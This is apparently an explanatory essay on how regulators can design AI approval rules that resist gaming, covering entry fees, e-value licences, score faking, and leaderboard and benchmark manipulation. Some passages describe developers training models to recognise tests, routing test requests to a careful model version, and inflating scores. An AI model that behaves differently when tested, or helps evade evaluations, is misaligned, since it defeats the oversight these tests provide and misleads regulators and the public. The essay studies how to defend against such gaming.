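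Now suppose the two claims are that the model is safe against biological misuse and that it is safe against hacking, and both must be true. The developer will say they are. Whichever claim the regulator tests, a model that fails only on the other one will pass. Glazer and Rubinstein call the general version of this problem the L-principle. It applies to one model that deserves approval and two that don't, each of which differs from the good one in a single respect. Under any rule that checks only one respect, the chances of a mistake on the three models add up to at least 100%. The regulator in this example will be wrong at least 25% of the time with or without the safety case, and could do equally well by refusing everyone.

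Free statements can also reduce a regulator's errors without eliminating them. Suppose a model needs to pass at least two of three tests, and every combination of results is equally likely. A regulator that runs one test without listening to the developer will be wrong 25% of the time. If the developer names two tests it says the model would pass, and the regulator tosses a coin to choose which one to run, the error rate falls to 19%. This rule never rejects a model that meets the requirement, but it has a 50% chance of approving a model that would pass only one of the three tests.

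A safety case for a frontier model would probably combine both structures. The model has to be safe against every serious kind of misuse, but any one of several defences may be enough for each kind. With the written argument, the regulator could avoid testing every defence, but it would still need at least one test for each kind of misuse.

The regulator should also insist on specific claims. An afternoon of testing could disprove "our filters block at least 99% of these requests", but "our filters are robust" is hard to contradict. Where the law penalises false statements, as California's does, a specific claim may also stop being free, because it is easier to prove false than a vague one.

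These benefits depend on who runs the chosen test. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the check always reveals the truth. But a developer that runs the test itself can point the regulator to whichever score is easiest to fake, even if that score measures its weakest defence.

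## Can an entry fee keep unsafe developers from applying?

A test that nobody can fake still gives wrong answers by chance. An unsafe model may pass by luck, and if approval is worth enough, its developer will pay to take that chance. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows how a regulator can make this gamble unprofitable. Its main example is drug approval, where a company has to pay for a clinical trial. An AI developer might instead pay the regulator a fee or pay for an independent evaluation.

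### The fee condition

Suppose an unsafe model passes the test with probability α, approval is worth R to its developer, and applying costs C. The developer pays C for certain and gets R with probability α, so it expects to gain αR − C. It has no reason to apply if

αR ≤ C.

If a safe model passes with a higher probability p, its developer gains by applying as long as pR is more than C. The regulator should therefore set the fee between αR and pR. As in the earlier example of a trial with volunteers, everyone pays the same but safe models pass more often. If the test can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, p equals α and no fee works. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) credits this approach to the economist Aleksey Tetenov, who in 2016 related a test's error rate to the ratio of cost to profit.

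Bates and colleagues give an example in which a trial costs $10 million, an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one passes 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million on the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it runs the trial. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will then be ineffective.

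The regulator could restore deterrence by raising the cost of applying to $50 million. It could also use a stricter test that ineffective drugs pass only 0.5% of the time, so that a company with an ineffective drug would expect to lose $5 million by applying.

Frontier AI looks more like the $1 billion case. But a $50 million fee would keep out some small developers with safe models. If approval is worth $50 million to a small company and its safe model has an 80% chance of passing, applying is worth only $40 million on average, which is less than the fee.

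### A licence that depends on the evidence

Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each applicant choose its own terms. The regulator issues a licence that caps the applicant's profit at an amount that depends on the test result. An applicant can propose any schedule of caps, as long as the average cap for an unsafe product would be no more than the fee.

Dividing such a schedule by the fee gives an *e-value*. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines this as a number calculated from the test results that is never negative and averages no more than one if the null hypothesis, here that the model is unsafe, is true. An e-value of 20 means that someone who bet $1 against the hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or worse if it were true, now has $20.

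An applicant that knows its product is good does best to choose an all-or-nothing licence, which is worth R if the product passes a test and nothing if it fails. An unsafe product would pass the test with probability C/R, where C is the entry fee. With a $10 million fee, a developer with a $1 billion market will choose a test that an unsafe product has a 1% chance of passing, and one with a $100 million market will choose a test with a 10% chance. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of either market, because the licence that comes with the easier test would cap the larger developer's profit at $100 million.

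The regulator also doesn't need to know what share of developers have unsafe models. Developers stay out if their unsafe models would be unprofitable, but if such models are profitable, enough of them could be submitted to make the scheme worse than refusing everyone. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu is best in the worst case exactly when it makes bad products unprofitable. A regulator that knew unsafe models were rare might do better with a looser test.

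A 10% error rate is alarming for a safety test, though. The fee condition only affects who applies. If the developer of an unsafe model applies anyway, perhaps because it is overconfident or doesn't know the model is unsafe, the model still has a one in ten chance of approval. Bates and colleagues treat the condition as a minimum, and an AI regulator should too. If a mistake could be catastrophic, the regulator should make the test as strict as it can without driving away safe developers.

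Capping profits would also be difficult. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't cap profits from the drugs it approves. An AI model can also be worth much more to its developer than the money it earns from sales. For example, a launch may raise the company's share price or help it attract investment for the next model. If the cap covers only sales, the developer's gain may be well above the R in the calculation.

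### How well does drug approval meet the condition?

Bates and colleagues checked three simplified versions of the FDA's rules. The standard route requires success in two trials, which an ineffective drug has a 0.0625% chance of achieving. A second route requires one trial with a stronger result, which an ineffective drug has a 0.5% chance of achieving. The loosest route requires only one success in two trials, which gives an ineffective drug a 4.94% chance of passing. The FDA rarely approves drugs on such weak evidence, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

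The table shows what a company could expect to gain by putting a placebo through trials that cost $50 million in total.

| Route | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

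The standard route deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs, while the loosest one doesn't deter it for a drug worth $10 billion. Tetenov concluded that an error rate of up to 15% would be low enough to deter bluffing for an average drug. Bates and colleagues are less optimistic because they consider cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. They deliberately chose a low trial cost, since a company that wanted to bluff would run the smallest trials it could. But they left out lawsuits, damage to reputation, and insurers' reluctance to pay for drugs with weak evidence, all of which make bluffing less attractive.

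*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* lets companies choose the size of their trials and also counts the harm from losing good drugs. If a drug is no better than existing treatments, its chance of passing equals the error rate the regulator has chosen. The company therefore breaks even when the error rate equals its costs divided by its revenue. The paper proves that a test stricter than this is never better for the regulator, because companies with worse drugs already stay out and the extra strictness only loses good drugs.

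The median fixed cost of a cancer drug is about $650 million in the paper's data. For a drug with revenue of $5 billion, the break-even error rate is about 13%, which fits the paper's estimate of 10% to 20%. For drugs with roughly median revenue, the break-even rate is close to the 5% that the FDA commonly uses. Companies with effective drugs for rare diseases may decide not to apply, because their revenue is too low to justify the cost of passing a 5% test.

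The two papers reach different conclusions about a drug worth $10 billion that has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. Bluffing is very profitable if it costs $50 million but loses money if it costs $650 million. Most of the larger figure is the cost of developing the drug, which deters a company that hasn't started development but not one that already has a failed drug. Bates and colleagues mention a "seemingly infinite supply" of such abandoned candidates.

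An AI developer is usually in the second position, because it has already paid to train a model by the time it finds out the model is unsafe. Even if training cost hundreds of millions of dollars, only the fee and the cost of the test can still affect whether the developer applies.

### Which safety standards can a fee enforce?

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. Their goal is a *perfect market outcome*, in which developers gain by entering the market if and only if their models meet the standard. This is close to the ideal outcome, except that developers sort themselves by deciding whether to apply.

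They describe each model by its *evidence distribution*, which gives the probability of every possible test result. Their main theorem is that some combination of a fee and licences achieves the perfect market outcome if and only if the evidence distributions of non-compliant models form a closed, convex set. Convex means a random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the boundary is non-compliant. Statisticians call such a set a *credal set*.

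Many sensible safety standards aren't convex, meaning that a mixture of two failing models can pass. Suppose a model must refuse more than 95% of dangerous biology requests and more than 95% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses 99% of the biology requests but only 93% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that owns both can send each request to one of them at random, with equal probability. This mixture refuses 96% of each kind of request, so it passes, although neither model has become any safer.

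Suppose the value of the licence depends on the response to one randomly chosen request. The licence's average value for the mixture is then halfway between its average values for A and B, so the regulator can't let the mixture recover the fee without making the licence profitable for A or B. The same would be true of a single model that refused 96% of both kinds of request, because its evidence looks identical to the mixture's.

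The easier half of the proof shows that the models a fee deters always form a convex set, because the average value of a licence is linear in the evidence distribution. For the other half, Singh and colleagues rely on the fact that a flat boundary can separate a closed, convex set from any point outside it. For each compliant model, they turn that boundary into a licence that is profitable for that model but not for any non-compliant one.

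The theorem treats the evidence as a single draw. A long test can largely avoid the difficulty, which is greater when evidence is scarce. Suppose the regulator tests a model on 5,000 independent requests of each kind and requires it to refuse at least 95.5% of each. A and B will almost never pass. A model that refuses exactly 95% of one kind passes at most about 5% of the time, however good it is on the other. The 96% mixture passes about 93% of the time. A fee slightly above 5% of the value of approval would therefore deter developers whose models fail either requirement, but not a developer with the mixture.

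The regulator may have reason not to admit the mixture, because it can be less safe than A or B alone. Suppose A and B each give the same response every time and fail on different requests. Someone who keeps asking the mixture will eventually get an answer to any request that either model would answer, so it blocks only 92% of each kind of request against that person. A regulator could detect this by repeating each request during the test.

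Singh and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with a standard that isn't convex. The regulator can ban every mixture of non-compliant models, but this also keeps out compliant models that produce the same evidence. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average, which is convex. The average is a poor choice for safety because, with equal weights and a 95% standard, model A's good biology score would make up for its weak hacking score, and the model would pass on its own.

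A standard that a model can meet with any one of several defences doesn't have this problem, because if two models each fail on every defence, so does any mixture of them. As with safety cases, the regulator's job is harder when a model has to be safe in several respects at once.

### Betting on the test results

One practical version of the licence works like a series of bets. The developer's stake starts at C, the amount of the fee. Before each test question, the developer chooses how much to bet on its model. If the standard is an average score of τ and the model scores h on the question, the regulator multiplies the stake by

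1 + λ(h − τ),

where λ is the size of the bet. At the end, the developer gets a licence worth the final stake, up to a cap of R.

For example, suppose the standard is a 95% refusal rate on dangerous requests, with each refusal scored as 1 and each failure as 0. With a bet of λ = 0.8, a refusal raises the stake by 4%, while a failure cuts it by 76%. A model that refuses exactly 95% of requests breaks even on average, and one that refuses 90% loses 4% per question. A model that refuses 99% will typically grow its stake from 15 to 250 in about 115 questions. One that refuses 96% should bet more cautiously and will need about 2,500 questions. The developer's bets thus replace its claims about safety, because betting heavily on an unsafe model would lose money on average.

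A developer of an unsafe model could also bet nothing. It would then hold a licence worth exactly what it paid, so it would be indifferent about entering the market. The approval rules discussed earlier had a similar weakness. Here, the regulator can fix it by starting the stake slightly below the fee.

In the first of three experiments by Singh and colleagues, a test had three possible results, and the regulator banned three distributions, each of which gave two of the results a 35% chance and the other a 30% chance. A developer that mixed the banned distributions equally produced each result a third of the time. A regulator that compared this evidence with each banned distribution separately granted a licence because the evidence matched none of them, but a regulator that tested against all mixtures of the banned distributions did not grant one.

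The second experiment used Waterbirds, an image collection for training AI models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land, so a model with ordinary training tends to rely on the background. Singh and colleagues treated this model as non-compliant and compared it with a compliant one they had trained to do well on its worst group of images. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. After an initial 300 samples, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap, while the other model's never recovered the fee. Almost all the difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land.

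This was a favourable test for the method, because the regulator had defined non-compliance using the model it wanted to exclude. An AI regulator wouldn't usually have an example of each unsafe model in advance.

The third experiment tested a fairness standard, which required a model's rates of positive predictions for two groups to differ by less than 0.6. Simulated providers whose models had a gap of 0.5 met the standard but did not take part. Only those with a gap of 0.45 or less did. The licence depended on differences between individual predictions, which overstate the gap between the groups. A true gap of 0.5 gives an average individual difference of 0.58, which is so close to the limit that a provider has little chance to profit from a bet. A convenient measure can therefore keep out borderline models that the regulator meant to allow.

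In a further simulation, the fee was 15% of the market's value. Non-compliant providers all entered once the test's error rate exceeded 15%. When the test was too strict, compliant models passed less than 15% of the time, so their providers stayed out as well. These experiments check the mathematics, but they don't show how companies would respond to such incentives. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may be averse to risk, make mistakes or coordinate with one another.

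### Testing that continues over time

A single fee deters much less if the developer can keep testing until it passes. A model with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The regulator could charge for every attempt, but a per-attempt fee suits repeated tests better than evidence that builds up gradually, as in a staged release.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the scheme to this case. The applicant pays once to enter and can stop whenever it likes. The regulator keeps a running measure of the evidence, called an *e-process*, that remains a valid e-value however the applicant decides when to stop. An applicant with a bad product therefore can't expect to profit by stopping at a lucky moment. Bates and colleagues also had a version with several rounds.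 It requires the regulator to fix the maximum number of rounds in advance, but has the advantage of letting the regulator charge for each one.

Chugg and colleagues let the regulator reward the applicant once at the end or in instalments. A bad product's evidence has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a level a, so a payment of r at that level costs the regulator at most r/a on average. To deter bad applicants, the regulator must keep the total of these average costs at or below the fee.

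With a $10 million fee, for instance, an applicant could receive $16 million when the evidence reaches 2, another $4 million at 4 and another $8 million at 8. Or the payments could be $2 million, $4 million and $64 million at the same levels. Under either schedule, a bad applicant expects to receive at most $10 million.

For AI, each payment could be permission for a wider release. An unsafe model could have up to a 50% chance of reaching the first level, where the first schedule would give it a substantial release. In Chugg and colleagues' setup, the regulator can't take back a reward it has already given. A regulator that feared serious harm would therefore do better with the second schedule, which saves most of the reward for strong evidence.

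### The test still has to be genuine

All these schemes assume that the test results are genuine. The regulator can rely on the developer's decision to apply, its bets and the test results instead of the developer's word that its model is safe. But the value of every licence depends on a sample of the model's behaviour that somebody has to collect honestly, even though Singh and colleagues write that their approach lets regulators bypass noisy, sample-based verification.

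Suppose approval is worth $1 billion, the fee is $50 million and an unsafe model passes an honest test 5% of the time. Its developer would expect $50 million from taking the test honestly, which only covers the fee. But if it can guarantee a pass by spending $2 million to fake the result, it pays $52 million in total and gains $948 million. To deter it, the regulator would have to charge at least $998 million. A safe developer with an 80% chance of passing honestly would then expect only $800 million in return, so it wouldn't apply unless it planned to fake its result too.

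In general, if faking guarantees a pass at a cost of F, the fee must be at least R − F to deter fakers and less than pR to attract honest developers of safe models. A fee can do both only if F is more than (1 − p)R, or $200 million in this example. An entry fee therefore can't make up for a test that is cheap to fake. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* leaves faking out of its model on the grounds that drug companies face high legal and reputational risks for falsifying results.

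The tested model also has to be the one that customers use. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined six AI providers and found that all of them reserved the right in their contracts to change or discontinue the service, and none guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Four offer versions that they intend to keep unchanged. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of the same model.

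A developer could therefore earn a licence with a careful version and later sell a different one, unless the regulator tied the licence to a fixed version or kept testing. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026), as described by Chugg and colleagues, uses tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring to design contracts that protect customers from a provider that secretly downgrades its model. A regulator could monitor safety in a similar way, but it would need to disguise its test requests as ordinary ones. Otherwise the developer could send the test requests to the careful version and customers' requests to the other.

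## What if developers differ in their skill at faking, or do not know how safe their model is?

The approval rules so far assume that all developers have the same gaming ability, γ, and that the regulator knows it. Real developers probably differ. In slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, gaming ability covers an applicant's skill at manipulation, its private gain from a better decision and its willingness to cheat. AI companies could vary in all of these, and a regulator can't easily observe any of them.

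Faking would do little damage if every developer did the same amount of it. If each adds 8 points to its score, the regulator can subtract 8 and recover the true scores. It can't do that when some add 2 points and others add 14, because it doesn't know how much each developer added.

### A safe model or a skilled faker?

Suppose again that safe models have a true score of 90, unsafe models have a true score of 70, and 60% of models are safe. The regulator breaks even by approving a model with a 75% chance of being safe, and it approves every model that scores 90. The cost of faking the missing 20 points now varies between developers, spread evenly from 2 to 22. A developer with an unsafe model fakes if its cost is less than the value of approval.

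| Value of approval | Developers of unsafe models that fake | Chance that a model scoring 90 is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 91% |
| 10 | 40% | 79% |
| 20 | 90% | 63% |

When approval is worth 5, few developers find faking worthwhile, so a score of 90 is good evidence of safety. When it is worth 20, nearly all of them fake, so the regulator learns little from a 90, even though the models and the test are the same.

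*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows this in a much more general model. Each applicant has a natural action, which corresponds to the true score, and a gaming ability. Observers see one number that mixes the two. As the stakes rise, they learn more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In the example, when approval is worth 20, a developer that submits a 70 must be among the 10% of developers for whom faking is most expensive.

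Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the number to more people can make it less informative for those who already saw it. A developer gains more from faking a safety score if it impresses customers and investors as well as the regulator. Publication duties like California's may therefore make scores less informative to the regulator, though they also give outsiders a chance to spot false ones.

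The problem is worse if the developers most willing to fake are also the ones that cut corners on safety. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* suggests a similar pattern among online sellers who pay for fake reviews. If the reward for a high score is large enough, a higher score can then be a sign that the model is less safe.

However, higher stakes don't always make scores less informative. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies a Brazilian exam that measured the quality of high schools until federal universities began using it for admissions, at different times in different states. When the stakes rose, the gap between private and public school students widened by about 10%, as you would expect if richer families bought test preparation. But the scores became 10–30% more closely correlated with whether students stayed in college and graduated. The private school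 students had improved at a broad range of skills useful in college.

Preparing an AI model for a safety test could have a similar benefit if the easiest way to score well is to make the model refuse dangerous requests everywhere. That would raise the true score, so it wouldn't be faking. Training a model to recognise tests would have no such benefit, and a regulator that sees only the score can't tell which the developer did.

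### Responding less strongly to the score

When approval is worth 20, the regulator in the example loses by approving every model that scores 90. If it instead approves these models 60% of the time, a score of 90 is worth 12 to a developer. Half of the developers with unsafe models then fake that score, and a model that scores 90 has exactly a 75% chance of being safe. The regulator gains nothing on average, but given the scores it receives, it has no reason to change its policy.

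The regulator can do better by promising to approve only 30% of models that score 90. A score of 90 is then worth 6, so only a fifth of the developers with unsafe models fake it, and a model that scores 90 has an 88% chance of being safe. The regulator gains 1.08 per applicant, far below the ideal gain of 6. As with the earlier lotteries, the regulator would have to keep its promise after seeing the scores.

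*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* works out this remedy for decisions that vary by degree, such as how widely a developer may release a model. The decision-maker multiplies the score by a weight and adds a constant. In the paper's numerical example, true scores and skill at faking vary equally and are unrelated. A naive decision-maker uses a weight of 1, and its squared error would be as large as if it had ignored the scores, even if it corrected for the average amount of faking. If it keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data, it ends up at 0.68, which removes 68% of that error.

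The best weight is 0.59, which removes 71%. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 has almost no downside, because 0.68 already fits the data that results from using it, and the lower weight improves the data by discouraging faking. The improvement is small in this example but can be very large when the applicants with the lowest true scores are also the best at faking.

The advice reverses if the decision-maker values gaming ability enough, as a Brazilian university might. In the same example, it reverses when gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the decision-maker wants to measure. A safety regulator has little reason to value gaming ability.

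A regulator can give a score less weight without letting developers choose whether to submit it. *The Test-Optional Puzzle* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2025) shows that, under a broad set of assumptions, a college never does worse by requiring test scores than by making them optional, because it can still decide how to use them. The same reasoning suggests that a regulator should require a score it doesn't fully trust and then give it less weight.

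### Choosing weights for several scores

A regulator with several scores can also move weight from one to another. Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies an intermediary that combines an applicant's scores into a total and shows only the total to a decision-maker. The best total gives some scores less weight than the data would justify, and others more, so that it is still right on average. Which scores lose weight depends on how much applicants differ in their ability to distort them, because a distortion that is the same for every applicant can be subtracted. The scores that lose weight therefore aren't necessarily the easiest to distort.

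In Ball's running example, two scores are equally accurate, but the ability to distort the second varies up to twice as much as the ability to distort the first. Without distortion, each would get a weight of one-third. When the ability to distort the second varies twice as much, a decision-maker that sees both scores and adjusts to the faking settles on weights of about 0.34 and 0.28. An intermediary that shows the decision-maker only a weighted total would choose about 0.35 and 0.27. If the decision-maker could see the separate scores, it would want to put some weight back on the second, which would encourage more faking.

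For AI, this might mean giving less weight to a refusal test that only some developers know how to game, and more to a trial that an outside laboratory runs. But in the example, hiding the separate scores improves accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a regulator could reasonably prefer to see them all.

Ball also finds that the more accurate a score is, the further its weight should be cut below what the data would justify. A more accurate score starts with a higher weight, which gives applicants more reason to distort it.

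### When a burden favours the wrong developer

In the linear model, a developer is willing to reach a bar if its true score plus its gaming ability, γ, is at least as high as the bar. The bar therefore sorts developers by that sum. Because γ rises with the value of approval, a company with a large market has a high γ even if it is no better at faking than others.

Suppose a careful start-up has a model with a true score of 0.4 and a γ of 0.3, while a careless large company has a model with a true score of −0.3 and a γ of 1.2. The true score and γ add up to 0.7 for the start-up and 0.9 for the large company. Any bar the start-up is willing to reach will also let in the large company, and a bar of 0.8 will let in only the large company. An unsafe model has the advantage whenever its developer's lead in gaming ability is bigger than the model's shortfall in true score. Other ordeals also select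 the wrong applicant when differences in wealth or market size outweigh the extra burden of having a worse model.

Less extreme variation in γ also reduces the regulator's gain. In the running example, a bar of 0.8 achieves the ideal outcome when every developer has a γ of 0.8. If half the developers have a γ of 0.4 and half have 1.2, only 80% of good models pass the same bar, and 10% of bad ones also pass. The regulator then gets 84% of the ideal gain, and no other fixed bar does better.

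The regulator could try to correct for this by asking developers how much they prepared for the tests. Vravosinos (2025), in *Multidimensional screening with substitutable attributes and costly verification*, shows why the regulator can't rely on their answers. In the paper's model, applicants have training, which they can prove or hide, and talent, which they can't prove. The evaluator can pay to check a measure that combines the two. An applicant with a lot of training may hide it so that a good result looks like talent. For a developer, training might be preparing for the tests, and talent might be the AI model's underlying safety.

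If talent counts for less in the measure than it does to the evaluator, the best rule accepts some unworthy applicants with a lot of training and rejects some worthy ones with little, even if the evaluator places no value on training. Part of this bias arises because the evaluator saves money by accepting highly trained applicants without a check. An AI regulator would probably not want to skip those checks, but some of the bias would remain even if it checked everyone.

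### What if the developer doesn't know?

A developer may know exactly how its model scores and still not know whether the model is safe. This may not matter for rules that depend only on the score. In Ball's model, for example, applicants don't know their own quality, and the results would still hold if they did. But an entry fee works by making developers with unsafe models stay away, which requires them to know that their models are unsafe.

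In the earlier example of a trial with volunteers, the trial costs 1.5, approval is worth 5, and safe models pass 80% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. If developers know whether their models are safe, only those with safe models apply. A developer that thinks its model is safe with probability q expects to gain 1 + 3q before subtracting the trial's cost, so it applies if q is above one-sixth. If developers know only that 60% of models are safe, they all apply. The regulator's gain per developer then falls from 4.8 to 2.4, because some unsafe models pass by luck.

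The regulator could raise the total cost of applying to 3.25, which would deter any developer that puts the chance of safety below 75%. But this sorts developers by how confident they are. Suppose two developers have equally unsafe models. One has looked hard for problems and thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is safe. The other has hardly looked and thinks the chance is 90%. Only the second applies, with a 20% chance of approval, so the developer that looked harder for problems loses that chance.

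### Why a developer may choose not to look

Developers can decide how much to find out about their model's safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that its model is safe, and an internal investigation costing 0.5 would show whether it is. The model already has the required score. The regulator also asks the developer to declare that it knows of no serious fault. A knowingly false declaration would cost 6 in expected penalties, more than the 5 that approval is worth.

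If the developer doesn't investigate, it can honestly make the declaration and gain 5. If it does, it has a 40% chance of finding a fault and having to give up the approval, so it expects to gain only 2.5. It therefore doesn't investigate. Raising the penalty to 60 wouldn't change this, because the developer never has to lie. Being able to repair any fault for 2 wouldn't be enough either, because the developer would still expect to gain only 3.7 by investigating.

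A law against false statements can discourage developers from learning how safe their models are. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might not protect a developer that avoided finding out, but someone would have to show what it should have done instead.

Liability for harm gives developers a better reason to investigate because it applies whether or not they knew about the fault. If launching an unsafe model cost this developer more than 6.25 in lawsuits and lost business, it would investigate. The regulator could also refuse approval to any developer that hadn't investigated. Investigating would then be worth 2.5 and not investigating worth nothing.

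### Making the search worth its cost

A requirement to investigate works only if the developer has a good enough chance of approval. *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2023, revised August 2026) analyses this problem for several applicants who compete for one prize. The applicants don't know at first how good they are, and they have to pay for evidence, which nobody can fake. If the evidence costs 10% of the prize's value, an evaluator can't get 20 similar applicants to all gather it at the same time, because each would have only a 5% chance of winning.

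The evaluator does better by asking applicants one at a time, in a secret random order, and stopping when one is good enough. Each applicant still has a 5% chance of winning but doesn't always have to gather evidence. When applicants differ, the evaluator gives extra points to those who are harder to persuade to gather evidence.

The idea of extra points also applies to an AI regulator, even though it has no single prize to award. Suppose a developer knows only that its model's true score is between −2 and 1, and a full investigation would cost 40% of the value of approval. If the regulator sets the bar at the standard of 0, the developer has a one in three chance of approval, so it won't investigate. Lowering the bar to −0.2 raises the chance to 40%, just enough to make investigating worth the cost. If the investigation is honest, the regulator approves a few models slightly below the standard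 and still gets 96% of the ideal gain.

A regulator that feared a catastrophe could instead keep the bar at 0 and pay one-sixth of the investigation's cost. Ben-Porath and colleagues rule out payments, but a government could subsidise safety research.

### Who decides when there is enough evidence?

Developers also choose when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study an applicant that gathers costly evidence step by step to persuade an evaluator. The applicant has no reason to continue testing once it has enough evidence for approval, so the approval standard affects how much the evaluator learns.

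Suppose testing costs nothing, evidence arrives in small steps, and the regulator sees every result. Both sides initially believe there is a 60% chance that the model is safe. If the regulator approves at 75%, the developer will test until the chance reaches 75% or the model is clearly unsafe. The developer will win approval 80% of the time, but the regulator will only break even on average. If the regulator requires 90%, the developer wins approval two-thirds of the time and the regulator gains an average of 4 per applicant. But when testing is expensive, too high a standard can deter developers from testing at all.

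Henry and Ottaviani conclude that when evidence is costly enough, society does best to let the applicant decide. That is a poor argument for letting AI developers approve their own models. Henry and Ottaviani judge what is best for society by adding the applicant's payoff to the evaluator's, and if a mistake could kill many people, testing would have to be extraordinarily expensive before it was worth skipping.

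The regulator also may not see every result. An earlier version of the paper, Henry and Ottaviani (2014), allows applicants to withhold information. A developer that can do this will keep testing and report only the results that help its case. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which researchers could use private information to choose a favourable sample. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but the evaluators didn't. A regulator's staff may therefore not discount selected evidence by the right amount.

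### Rewarding bad news

Some developers work on their evidence to show that a safe model is safe, and others to hide that a model is unsafe. In *Testing under Information Manipulation*, Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun find that the right standard depends on which kind of effort matters more. Suppose the regulator thinks most models are unsafe. If it mainly worries about developers hiding problems, it should usually set a harsher standard than the evidence alone would justify, so that fewer of them try. If it mainly wants developers of safe models to produce better evidence, it should often set a softer one, so that the effort seems worthwhile.

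Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun also consider a rule that first asks applicants whether they are fit. The best version tests only those who say yes. Applicants will say no only if they do as well as they would by bluffing, so the rule may have to give them some chance of acceptance without a test. For AI, the reward for reporting a serious fault could be a limited release to vetted customers.

This wouldn't be enough to make the developer in the earlier example look for faults. If a limited release were worth 3, investigating would be worth 3.7, but saying nothing would still be worth 5. The regulator would also have to refuse full approval to developers that hadn't investigated. And it would need a way to judge the investigation, because a developer can spend 1,000 hours looking where it expects to find nothing.

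A regulator could compare the developer's list of faults with what outside testers find. If the testers find ten serious faults, a developer that had already reported nine of them probably searched well, while one that had reported only two probably didn't. If the regulator required both to make repairs but approved the first sooner, developers would have a reason to find and report faults. If it looked only at the number of faults reported, the second developer would seem safer.

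## How costly is it now to fake an AI score, and in which direction?

Every approval rule described so far depends on what it costs a developer to move a score by a point. Nobody has measured that cost for a frontier model, but researchers have measured how far some scores can move, and in several cases their method gives a rough idea of the cost.

Most of this evidence concerns scores that developers want to be high because customers look at them. But a developer seeking approval may want a low score on a test of dangerous skills, and a low score is much easier to fake than a high one.

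### Testing many versions and keeping the best

On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers advertise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some developers privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

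To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

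If the site scored 27 identical copies of a model, each with a 95% margin of error of 21 points, the best would beat the average by about 20 points through luck alone. Having many versions scored would cost a developer little, because it usually has several candidates near the end of training anyway and the site's visitors vote for free.

Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a developer gains less from luck by picking the best-scoring one. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions offer as much scope for selection as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar they are. They also found that in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, the gap was too small to rule out chance even if each developer had tried only one version. *Dropping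 Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes in a vote-based ranking can change which models come top.

Developers may also submit a different version of a model for scoring than the one they release. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the public release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

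### When the answers leak

Some scores rise without anyone trying to raise them. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software. The correct fixes are also public, so they can end up in a model's training data. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six tests of this kind and found that more than 85% of the software projects behind them appear in the largest public collection of training code, and that more than half of the fixes were still in place in the projects.

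Wu and colleagues designed a check that works even when a developer keeps its training data secret. It gives the model the beginnings of distinctive lines from a project and counts how many it completes exactly. If the project seems to have been in the training data, the check then looks for the fix in the project's last version before that data ends. Removing the flagged questions lowered the success rates of the top ten entries by more than 20% on medium-difficulty tasks, so a score of 50% would become less than 40%. The flagged questions may also have been easier, which would exaggerate the effect. The drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, so newer models seem to rely much less on remembered answers.

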